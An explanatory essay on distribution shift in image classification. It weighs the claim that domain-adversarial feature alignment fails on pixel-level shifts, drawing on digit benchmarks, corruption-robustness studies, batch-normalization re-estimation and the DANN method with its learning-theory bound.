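# Distribution shift and domain-adversarial training: why aligning features can fail when images differ at the pixel level

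## Training data, deployment data and the kinds of shift between them

People train an image classifier on labelled examples, then run it on images that someone else took, often with another camera, in another place or in different weather. Accuracy tends to fall when the two sets of images differ. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning concerned with recovering the lost accuracy without labelling a whole new training set. One method, domain-adversarial training, adjusts the classifier's internal representation of images until a second network cannot predict which data set an image came from. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues wrote in *CyCADA* (2017) that such methods sometimes miss differences in the pixels themselves. Whether that is right, and how much of the problem it explains, depends a good deal on what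 counts as a pixel-level difference.

### Domains and three kinds of shift

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, treat a domain as a probability distribution over pairs: an input X, such as an image, and its label Y. The labelled training data come from the source domain. The data on which the model has to work come from the target domain. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so that P(X, Y) in one domain differs from P(X, Y) in the other. There are two ways to split that joint distribution:

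P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is how common each image is, P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given image, P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X | Y) is how common each image is within a class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors change between training and deployment.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested only on cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the training photographs, but a cartoon cat is still labeled a cat.

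Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms stay the same while the share of people infected rises and falls. Suppose 90% of infected people cough and 10% of healthy people do. Someone with a cough has a 90% chance of being infected if half the population is infected, but only a 50% chance if a tenth is. A classifier fitted to the first population will therefore diagnose far too many people in the second. Once the new proportions are known, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities.

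*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) defines **conditional shift** as a change in P(X | Y) while P(Y) stays the same. For example, many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American reader can take for a 7. When a digit classifier is moved from American to European forms, there may be just as many ones as before, but they look different. A shape that used to mean 7 now often means 1, so the labelling rule, P(Y | X), has changed too. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) makes the general point that a change in P(X | Y) changes both P(X) and P(Y | X).

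Conditional shift is in general impossible to correct without target labels, because many different versions of P(X | Y) would fit the same unlabelled images. Correction can be possible when the change has a restricted form. The 2020 paper on graphical models gives the example of shifting and rescaling X, which includes a uniform change of brightness and contrast.

These categories overlap. In the cartoon example, the images of cats have changed, so P(X | Y) has changed too, but this counts as covariate shift because the labelling rule is assumed to stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* attributes the difference between covariate and label shift mostly to the assumed causal direction, from input to label or from label to input. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), it is impossible to tell from the data alone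 which of the two has occurred. Real shifts also come in mixtures. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, separates changes in appearance, class proportions and context (layout, object scale, crowding), but warns that these causes are not independent.

The classical remedy for covariate shift weights each source example by p_target(x) / p_source(x), so that examples typical of the target count for more. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that this fails when the source does not cover the target, which is typical of high-dimensional data. For example, reweighting photographs cannot produce cartoons. This is one reason researchers working on images turned to changing the representation or the images themselves.

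### Adapting without target labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner gets labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and has to produce a classifier that makes few errors on the target. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target, and in practice target labels are sometimes used to choose settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the adaptation term. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) reported finding no universally applicable way to choose these settings without target labels. For their digit experiments, they used 1,000 labelled target images to tune every method they compared. Accuracies obtained this way are probably somewhat better than a user with no target labels would get.

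Two baselines make the results readable. The source-only baseline is the target-domain accuracy of a model trained on source data with no adaptation. The target-trained baseline is the accuracy of a model trained on the target with its labels revealed. Ganin and colleagues report how much of the gap between them a method closes:

share of gap closed = (adapted − source-only) / (target-trained − source-only)

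If the baselines are 50% and 90%, an adapted model at 70% has closed half the gap.

Both baselines depend on more than the data. In *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Bousmalis, Silberman and colleagues (2016) call the target-trained figure a weak upper bound because a good adapted model can beat it, as theirs did on one pair of digit sets. The source-only figure varies even more. For a model trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Ganin and colleagues report 54.9% accuracy, while *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports 82.4% with a network that also rescales each image's pixel intensities. A large gain may therefore be worth less than a small one if it was measured against a weaker baseline.

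### Low-level and high-level differences

The terms for pixel-level differences come from computer vision and are looser than the statistical categories, which are not defined in terms of pixels. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis and colleagues define low-level differences as those due to noise, resolution, illumination and colour, and high-level differences as those in the number of classes, the types of objects, and geometry such as position and pose. In their later paper on pixel-level adaptation, they assume that the differences between domains are mainly low-level.

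Aljundi and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Lightweight Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Convolutional Filter Reconstruction*, define "low-level shift" differently, as shift that affects all the images uniformly, such as a change in lighting or colour. They call everything else "generic shift", including differences in viewpoint and in the appearance of objects. The two schemes lead to different classifications of Office, a standard benchmark that contains product pictures from Amazon and pictures of office objects from a webcam and a better camera. Aljundi and Tuytelaars count the contrast between Amazon's white backgrounds and the webcam's cluttered ones as generic shift, while *Domain Separation Networks* lists background texture in Office as low-level. There is no agreed formal definition for choosing between them.

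A workable test for pixel-level shift is whether changing the pixel values of either the source or the target images, without regard to what they depict, could remove the difference. Aljundi and Tuytelaars built a case that passes, a greyscale copy of the Amazon images. Converting the colour originals to grey removes the difference, and the conversion works the same way for a backpack and a lamp. The test has to allow changes in either direction because going back from grey to colour would require knowing what the objects are. A change of viewpoint fails, since no recolouring turns the front of a chair into its side. A difference in backgrounds passes as long as the backgrounds carry no information about the label and can be swapped without first finding the object.

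By this test, most real datasets fall somewhere between the two kinds of shift, as Office does. Bousmalis and colleagues left Office out of both papers because it mixes the two. Its motorcycle class contains things that are not motorcycles, its backpack class includes a laptop, and some objects appear in only one pose. Excluding it is reasonable for studying low-level shift, but it means that the evidence for these methods comes from data chosen to suit their assumption.

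### The digit data sets

Much of the evidence on domain-adversarial training comes from four sets of small digit images, each with the ten classes 0 to 9. Researchers still use these old datasets. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), for example, includes MNIST, SVHN and USPS among its benchmarks.

| Data set | What the images show | Training / test images |
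|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, white on black, 28 × 28 pixels | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| USPS | Handwritten digits from US mail, greyscale, 16 × 16 pixels | 7,291 / 2,007 |
| SVHN | House numbers cropped from Google Street View, colour, 32 × 32 pixels | 73,257 / 26,032, plus 531,131 extra |
| MNIST-M | MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs | 59,001 training images |

MNIST-M is the nearest thing to a pure low-level shift, because Ganin and colleagues manufactured it from MNIST. They took a digit image and a random patch from a colour photograph and computed, for the pixel at row i and column j in colour channel k,

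output(i, j, k) = | digit(i, j, k) − photo(i, j, k) |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a black background pixel in the digit image is 0 and leaves the photo unchanged. A white stroke pixel is 1 and inverts the photo, so the digit appears as a region of inverted colour. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 becomes 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Every MNIST-M image keeps the shape and label of the original MNIST digit, and the formula is the same for a 3 and an 8, so the pair passes the test. People find the result only slightly harder to read, but a network trained on MNIST has much more difficulty because neither the background nor the stroke has a constant colour any more.

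The MNIST and USPS datasets are similar. Both contain greyscale images of handwritten digits, and *Generate To Adapt* (2017) describes both as captured under constrained conditions. Resizing the images and adjusting their contrast and stroke thickness should remove much of the difference between the datasets. The remaining difference would be in how different groups of people write their digits.

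Going from SVHN to MNIST mixes different kinds of shift. Some of the differences are plainly low-level, namely colour, blur, shadows and uneven lighting. Several differences would remain even if one converted every house number to grey and evened out the contrast.

SVHN and MNIST digits differ in shape. House numbers are mostly printed or cast in standard fonts, and *Domain Separation Networks* notes that SVHN has little variation in digit shape, whereas MNIST has many elastic distortions and strokes of varying thickness. A filter that ignores content cannot turn a printed 4 into a handwritten one with an open top. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*, each SVHN crop centres on one character but may have distractors at the sides, which are often other digits of the same address. MNIST images contain only one digit, and removing the distractors from an SVHN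 crop requires knowing which strokes belong to them. House numbers also appear both light on dark and dark on light, so inverting every image would not give them all the same polarity.

SVHN and MNIST also differ in class frequencies. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) reports that about 19% of SVHN training digits are ones and 6% are nines, while each MNIST class makes up between 9% and 11%. Based on these rounded figures, about one in seven SVHN images would need a different label for the class proportions to match. This difference is label shift, and changing the pixels cannot correct it.

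So SVHN and MNIST, the pair that Hoffman and colleagues call "difficult", differ in at least three ways that are not low-level. *Domain Separation Networks* also used this pair, even though it assumes that the high-level properties of its domains have similar distributions. If a method does badly on SVHN to MNIST, that result alone does not identify the cause.

### The claim and its two reasons

*CyCADA* (2017) says in its abstract that adversarial models working on features "sometimes fail to capture pixel-level and low-level domain shifts". It proposes a method that translates images from one domain into the style of the other and can also align features. The conference version (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2018) applies the criticism to "feature space methods" generally, and adds that methods working on images sometimes fail to include the high-level knowledge that the task needs.

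The claim that feature alignment sometimes fails when the shift is low-level is logically weak, because one example is enough to prove it. The more interesting claim is that it fails because the shift is low-level. The introduction to the 2017 paper gives two reasons why feature alignment might fail, but cites no experiment there for either.

Aligning features can fail because matching their overall distributions does not necessarily match the classes. Target features of cars might land on source features of bicycles, and a network that compares only the overall distributions would not detect the error. This could happen under any kind of shift, not just a pixel-level one. Unequal class frequencies make it more likely. SVHN, for example, has a surplus of 1s, so matching the distributions forces some of them to align with other digits.

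The other reason, Hoffman and colleagues argue, is that alignment at the higher layers can miss variation in low-level appearance that is crucial to the task. Early layers of a deep network respond to edges, colours and textures, and later layers to larger parts of objects. Aljundi and Tuytelaars found related evidence in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Source and target images were easier to tell apart by the outputs of its first layer than by those of later layers, and the shift affected some first-layer filters much more than others. This supports the idea that the shift can appear in early layers, but it does not show that aligning later layers fails to remove it.

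If the second reason matters more, domain-adversarial training should struggle on MNIST-M, where only the pixels changed, and translating the images should fix the problem. If the first matters more, the training should fail most where shapes and class frequencies differ, and translation alone may not help much. In the 2017 paper's digit results, translation alone did worse than feature alignment on SVHN to MNIST.

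## How low-level image changes reduce a classifier's accuracy

In their complaint, Hoffman and colleagues assume that low-level shift does serious harm. Researchers can test this by altering images without changing their content or labels. Accuracy can fall for two reasons. The alteration may have erased information that any viewer would need, as heavy blur does, or it may have left the information in a form that was absent from the training images. Adaptation can help only with the second problem. One way to separate the two is to train another network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

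### Filtering out fine detail

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) ran this control on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. They used SVHN and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of each data set. In one, they deleted every wave above a cut-off frequency, which blurs the image. In the other, they chose about a tenth of the waves at random and deleted them from every image, which leaves visible artefacts and sometimes odd colours. They argued that people can still recognise the objects, but supported this with example images rather than a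 test of human viewers.

They then trained a network on each version and tested it on all of them. These are the error rates of their 200-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Error on originals | Error on blurred | Error on randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Blurred | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

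Blurring the test images raised the ordinary network's error by 18 points. A network trained on blurred images got only 7.1% of them wrong, so the information lost to blurring accounts for about 2 of those points. The other 16 or so come from the mismatch between the sharp training images and the blurred test images.

On SVHN the split was more even. Blurring raised the error from 1.9% to 8.3%, and a network trained on blurred digits still had an error of 4.9%, so nearly half of the rise came from lost information. Based on the mask sizes that Jo and Bengio give, the SVHN filter kept about 6% of the frequencies, compared with 37% for CIFAR-10.

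The network trained on the original images depended on fine detail and did badly without it, and more than doubling the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely helped. But the network trained on blurred images did slightly better on the originals than on blurred test images, so it had learned something that carried over. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Jo and Bengio's conclusion that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities and not abstract concepts. Training on all three versions of the images nearly closed the gaps, although Jo and Bengio doubted that this would protect a network against some other alteration.

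### Fifteen common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test designed to be closer to the damage that cameras, weather and file formats do. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). The networks are trained only on clean images.

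Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, the older classifier. For corruption c, summing over severities s,

corruption error(c) = Σ error(s, c) / Σ AlexNet's error(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that became a standard point of comparison, scored 76.7%.

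ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images correctly. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that it classified only 39.2% of corrupted images correctly. Its error rate varied greatly with the type of corruption, from about 32% under changed brightness to 71% under Gaussian noise, the random speckle typical of photographs taken in poor light. These two rates come from multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's raw error rates.

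Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much each network's error rose above its own clean error. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, and they concluded that robustness had barely changed while accuracy had improved a lot. Part of the difference between the two scores arises because AlexNet already misclassified 43.5% of clean images, so its error had less room to rise.

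ImageNet-C shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose on corrupted images, but it doesn't include a matching network trained on each corruption. It therefore separates the effect of mismatch between training and test images from the effect of lost information less well than Jo and Bengio's experiment does. At the highest severity, some of the accuracy loss is surely unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing image representations, omits that level because the damage often obscures the object. Elastic stretching is also a doubtful example of low-level shift, since it bends local shapes.

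### Texture, shape and local detail

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that CNNs recognise objects mostly by texture, which would explain why a network needs fine detail even when the outline of a cat is still visible. They made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

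Geirhos and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when the texture of its images changes. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% on photographs to 16.4% on the stylized images, while one trained on stylized images reached 79.0% on them. So at least 62.6 of the 76.5 lost points came from the mismatch between training and test images. The network trained on stylized images also reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs.

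Later studies have found problems with the texture-bias score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the mixed images are hard for anyone to interpret. Agreement among human participants was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing from all 1,000 classes, ImageNet-trained CNNs identified the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. A ratio of two such small numbers can change a lot even if the network gets no better at recognising shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raises the shape score even when the shapes and the network stay the same.

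Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dropped the mixed images and removed one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a finer 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The figures below are the share of original accuracy that remained:

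| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches instead of scanning it with filters.

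Burgert and colleagues concluded that older CNNs relied on local shape, not texture. I would put less weight on the comparison between those two columns than they do, because the treatments were not equally strong.

In the study's own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The safer interpretation is that older CNNs depended heavily on some kind of small-scale detail, and that better training reduced this dependence.

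Which image details matter also depends on the task. In the same study, removing texture reduced accuracy most for networks trained on satellite images, compared with networks in the other fields, and removing colour reduced it most for those trained on medical images.

It is unclear how far texture bias explains the errors on ImageNet-C. Geirhos and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3% by training it on stylized and ordinary images together. But Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that stylized training may help for reasons other than shape bias, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations in which several assumptions of this kind failed.

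### From altered pixels to wrong labels

Changes to an image's pixels can alter the outputs of a network's first layer. For example, a first-layer filter may detect edges by adding up the pixels on one side of a small patch and subtracting those on the other. Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the filter's output, because the extra brightness cancels out, but halving the contrast halves it. Blur also shrinks the output, especially for filters that respond to fine stripes, and noise makes it fluctuate even over a blank wall.

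In many CNNs the outputs then go through batch normalization, which puts each channel (the outputs of one filter) on a standard scale:

normalized output = (output − μ) / σ

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. After training, the network normally uses stored values estimated from the training set. These stored values are wrong for images whose channel outputs have a different mean or spread.

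Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and lower contrast halves all its outputs, giving a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing with the stored training values then gives a mean of (2 − 4) / 2 = −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of the 0 and 1 that the next layer was trained on. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a unit that switches on above zero was active for half of the training values but is now active for only about 2%. Later layers combine many such channels using weights fitted to the old values, so the final layer can assign the image to the wrong class.

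Schneider and colleagues measured this mismatch in ResNet-50 by comparing the stored statistics with those of corrupted images. Within each group of corruptions, the error rose almost linearly with the distance between the two sets of statistics. The mismatch was largest in the first and last parts of the network, so the effect on early filters is only part of the explanation. The researchers suggest that the early mismatch reflects simple changes such as brightness and contrast, and the late mismatch more complex ones.

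### Re-estimating the stored statistics

If wrong statistics cause some of the errors, correcting the statistics should remove those errors. Schneider and colleagues tested this by recomputing μ and σ on unlabelled corrupted images, separately for each corruption and severity, without changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 CNNs tested from a standard software library improved, often by about 10 points of mCE. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reported significant gains from the same technique.

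The method does not need many images. With few available, Schneider and colleagues blended the old and new statistics:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_source + n/(N + n) · μ_target

Here n is the number of target images, and N sets how much weight the stored value keeps. The variances are blended in the same way. With N = 16, a single target image has a weight of only 1/17, yet using it lowered the mCE to 71.4%.

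Error fell on all 15 corruptions, but the repair was far from complete on any of the four groups. The last column below gives the share of the added error, meaning the error above the clean rate of 23.9%, that the new statistics removed:

| Corruptions | Error before | Error after | Added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 30% |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 22% |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 33% |
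| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 42% |
| All 15 | 60.8% | 49.3% | 31% |

Accuracy on blurred images improved least, which makes sense because rescaling cannot restore erased detail. Schneider and colleagues wrote that differences in means and variances can mostly explain the loss of accuracy, but their figures support this for about a third of the loss. The rest comes from some mixture of lost information and differences beyond mean and variance, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

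The repair also depends on the shift being the same across images. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, it lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one set of averages cannot fit both fog and noise. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against new backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 fails on them, the error stayed above 99%. This fits Aljundi and Tuytelaars's definition of low-level shift as one that affects all images uniformly.

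Corrupted images also reduce the accuracy of networks without batch normalization, so batch normalization is not the underlying cause. ResNet-50 versions built without it had a mean corruption error (mCE) of about 72%, better than the ordinary network but much worse than the one with corrected statistics. These versions have no stored statistics, so they can't be corrected in the same way.

These results bear on the claim in *CyCADA*. Re-estimating the statistics is a simple form of feature alignment, because it gives each channel the same mean and spread in both domains. It recovered part of the accuracy lost to pixel-level changes without changing the pixels, so aligning features can help with this kind of shift. But it acts on every normalized layer, starting near the input, so the results don't rule out the narrower claim that aligning only the higher layers misses low-level variation.

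### What has changed in recent models

The corrupted images in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to networks trained only on clean photographs, but models trained on web images have already seen plenty of blur, noise and JPEG damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images in LAION-400M, a large web collection, that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. They argue that high scores on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity rather than an ability to handle new kinds of damage.

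Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimating the batch normalization statistics of a large CNN trained on ImageNet cut its mean corruption error (mCE) from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE started at 51.7% and barely improved, and a still larger network got slightly worse. Broad training had apparently removed most of the mismatch that re-estimation can fix.

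Li and colleagues built six distortions to replace the less strange ones in ImageNet-C. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Across 58 models, accuracy was much lower and more varied than on ImageNet-C. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, whereas people had outperformed the models in earlier comparisons. Some of the distortions are not purely low-level, since they cover parts of the object with stickers or geometric shapes.

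Features have also become more stable. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared 100 ImageNet photographs with blurred and low-resolution copies and found that DINOv2, a model trained without labels, produced features for the copies that were close to those of the originals, despite large changes in the pixels. DINOv2's successor was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared in *DINOv3* (2025).

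Smaller models still often fail on corrupted images. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), a CLIP model of modest size averaged 28.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, even with a method that adapts it during testing. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested small vision transformers that merge or drop parts of the image representation to run faster. On newer corruptions at the highest severity, their accuracy ranged from about 18% to 70% depending on the corruption.

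Vision transformers generally do not use stored batch statistics, so the 2020 repair does not directly apply to them, but their features can still shift. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that as corruption gets more severe, CLIP's features vary less both within each class and between classes. The features of images from different classes end up closer together, so a classifier has smaller differences to separate them by.

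## How domain-adversarial training aligns features

Re-estimating batch normalization statistics matches only the mean and spread of each channel. Domain-adversarial training changes the network's learned weights to try to match the whole distribution of features, including how the channels vary together. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) showed how to do this with ordinary training software. Ganin and colleagues then developed the method into the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Researchers still use DANN as a standard baseline. For example, *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) used it as a comparison for recognising emotions in speech.

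### The three parts and the objective

DANN has three networks. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The label predictor turns those features into a probability for each class. The domain discriminator turns the same features into a probability that the image came from the source domain. After training, the feature extractor and label predictor classify target images without the discriminator.

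In most of their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues used extractors with two or three convolutional layers. The discriminator had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or a single layer of 100 units when MNIST was the source. They admitted that these sizes were arbitrary and that tuning them might improve the results.

Each training step uses 64 labeled source images and 64 unlabeled target images. The source images go through the label predictor, and the label loss L_y is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. All 128 images go through the discriminator, and the domain loss L_d is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct domain. If the discriminator gives the correct domain a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it cannot tell the domains apart and gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

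The training objective combines the two losses:

E = L_y(source) − λ · [L_d(source) + L_d(target)]

Each loss is an average over the images of that domain, and λ (lambda) weights the domain loss. Training adjusts the extractor and label predictor to make E small, and the discriminator to make E large. Because the domain loss has a minus sign, the discriminator raises E by identifying the domain more accurately. The extractor lowers E by producing features that predict the source labels well but identify the domain badly.

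In practice, all three networks change a little at every step. Writing θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the weights of the extractor, label predictor and discriminator, and μ for the learning rate, the updates are:

θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The gradient ∂L/∂θ points in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The label predictor and the discriminator each lower their own loss. The extractor lowers the label loss but raises the domain loss, because the second minus sign in its update reverses the domain-loss gradient.

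### The gradient reversal layer

Standard training software computes gradients by backpropagation, working from the outputs back towards the input, and updates the weights by subtracting them. Applied directly to this network, this procedure would lower both losses, so the extractor would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart.

Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Suppose that increasing a feature would raise the domain loss, with a gradient of 0.3. If λ is 0.5, the layer passes back −0.15, so gradient descent pushes the feature up instead of down. The layer has no weights, and a single backward pass gives all three updates.

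With the reversal layer in place, the software minimises the sum of the label loss and the domain loss, as the 2014 paper states. The later journal version puts a minus sign before the domain loss. That looks like a mistake, since it would reverse the gradient a second time and train the discriminator to maximise its own loss.

Ganin and colleagues did not keep λ constant. They raised it during training according to

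λ_p = 2 / (1 + exp(−γ · p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed and γ (gamma) is 10. At the start, λ is 0. At 10% of training, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so λ is 2 / 1.37 − 1, or about 0.46. It reaches 0.76 at 20% and 0.99 at the halfway point. The slow start protects the extractor from the discriminator's early gradients, which are mostly noise. The schedule applies only to the extractor, and the discriminator learns at the full rate throughout.

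Ganin and colleagues did not tune γ, and others have copied their value. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses the same formula, with γ at 10, for reconstructing magnetic resonance images. But Kaloga and Kodrasi warn that DANN can be sensitive to the schedule and to the relative sizes of the extractor and discriminator. They chose γ without using target labels, and across 12 pairs of speech collections in different languages, DANN averaged 8.2 percentage points worse than no adaptation.

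A small example from Ganin and colleagues shows the effect when the method works. The source data were 300 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target data were unlabeled and had the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points accurately but misclassified some target points. With adversarial training, the same network classified both sets perfectly. In the ordinary network's features, some clusters of target points contained no source points, while in DANN's features the target points were spread evenly among the source points.

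### Measuring the distance between domains

The argument for mixing the domains comes from learning theory and depends on a measure of how far apart two domains are. One candidate is the largest difference, over all possible sets of images, between the probabilities that the two domains give to the same set. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) reject this measure because nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample. It is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every set of images, while a given type of classifier can make errors only on certain sets.

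They use the H-divergence instead, which considers only the sets that some classifier in a chosen family H can pick out:

d_H(S, T) = 2 · largest value, over all h in H, of | P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1) |

Here h is a classifier that outputs 1 or 0, and P_S and P_T are probabilities in the source and target domains. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2. If some h outputs 1 for 95% of source images and 5% of target images, the divergence is at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8.

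Estimating this quantity amounts to training a domain discriminator. Take equal numbers of source and target images, and let h answer 1 for "source". Its error rate e is the average of its error rates on the two domains:

e = ½ · [1 − P_S(h = 1)] + ½ · P_T(h = 1)

Rearranging gives P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1) = 1 − 2e, so the estimated divergence is

2(1 − 2e)

An error of 0.5, no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0, and an error of 0.05 gives 1.8. This estimate is usually called the proxy A-distance, or proxy distance for short.

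The estimate depends on the discriminator, and a poor one makes the domains look closer than they are. Finding the best discriminator is computationally intractable even when H contains only linear classifiers, so researchers use one that ordinary training can find.

### The bound on target error

In the 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues proved that every classifier h in the family satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + best joint error

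The bound also includes a sampling term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows. The source error is how often h is wrong on source images. The divergence measures the difference between the two domains that classifiers of this type can detect. The best joint error is the sum of the source and target errors of another classifier, h\*, the member of the family for which that sum is lowest. The sum is low only if one classifier can do well on both domains.

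The divergence in this formula is a variant of the H-divergence. It considers the sets of images on which two classifiers in H disagree. This makes the proof short:

- On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree.
- By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on the target at most ½ · divergence more often than on the source.
- On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

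Adding these up gives the bound. For example, suppose h is wrong on 3% of source images, and h\* is wrong on 2% of source images and 3% of target images. If rates of disagreement differ between the domains by at most 10 points, the target error of h is at most 3 + 10 + (2 + 3) = 18%.

DANN trains on the source labels to reduce the source error and uses adversarial training to try to reduce the divergence. It does not control the best joint error, which can rise as the features change. Measuring that error requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier.

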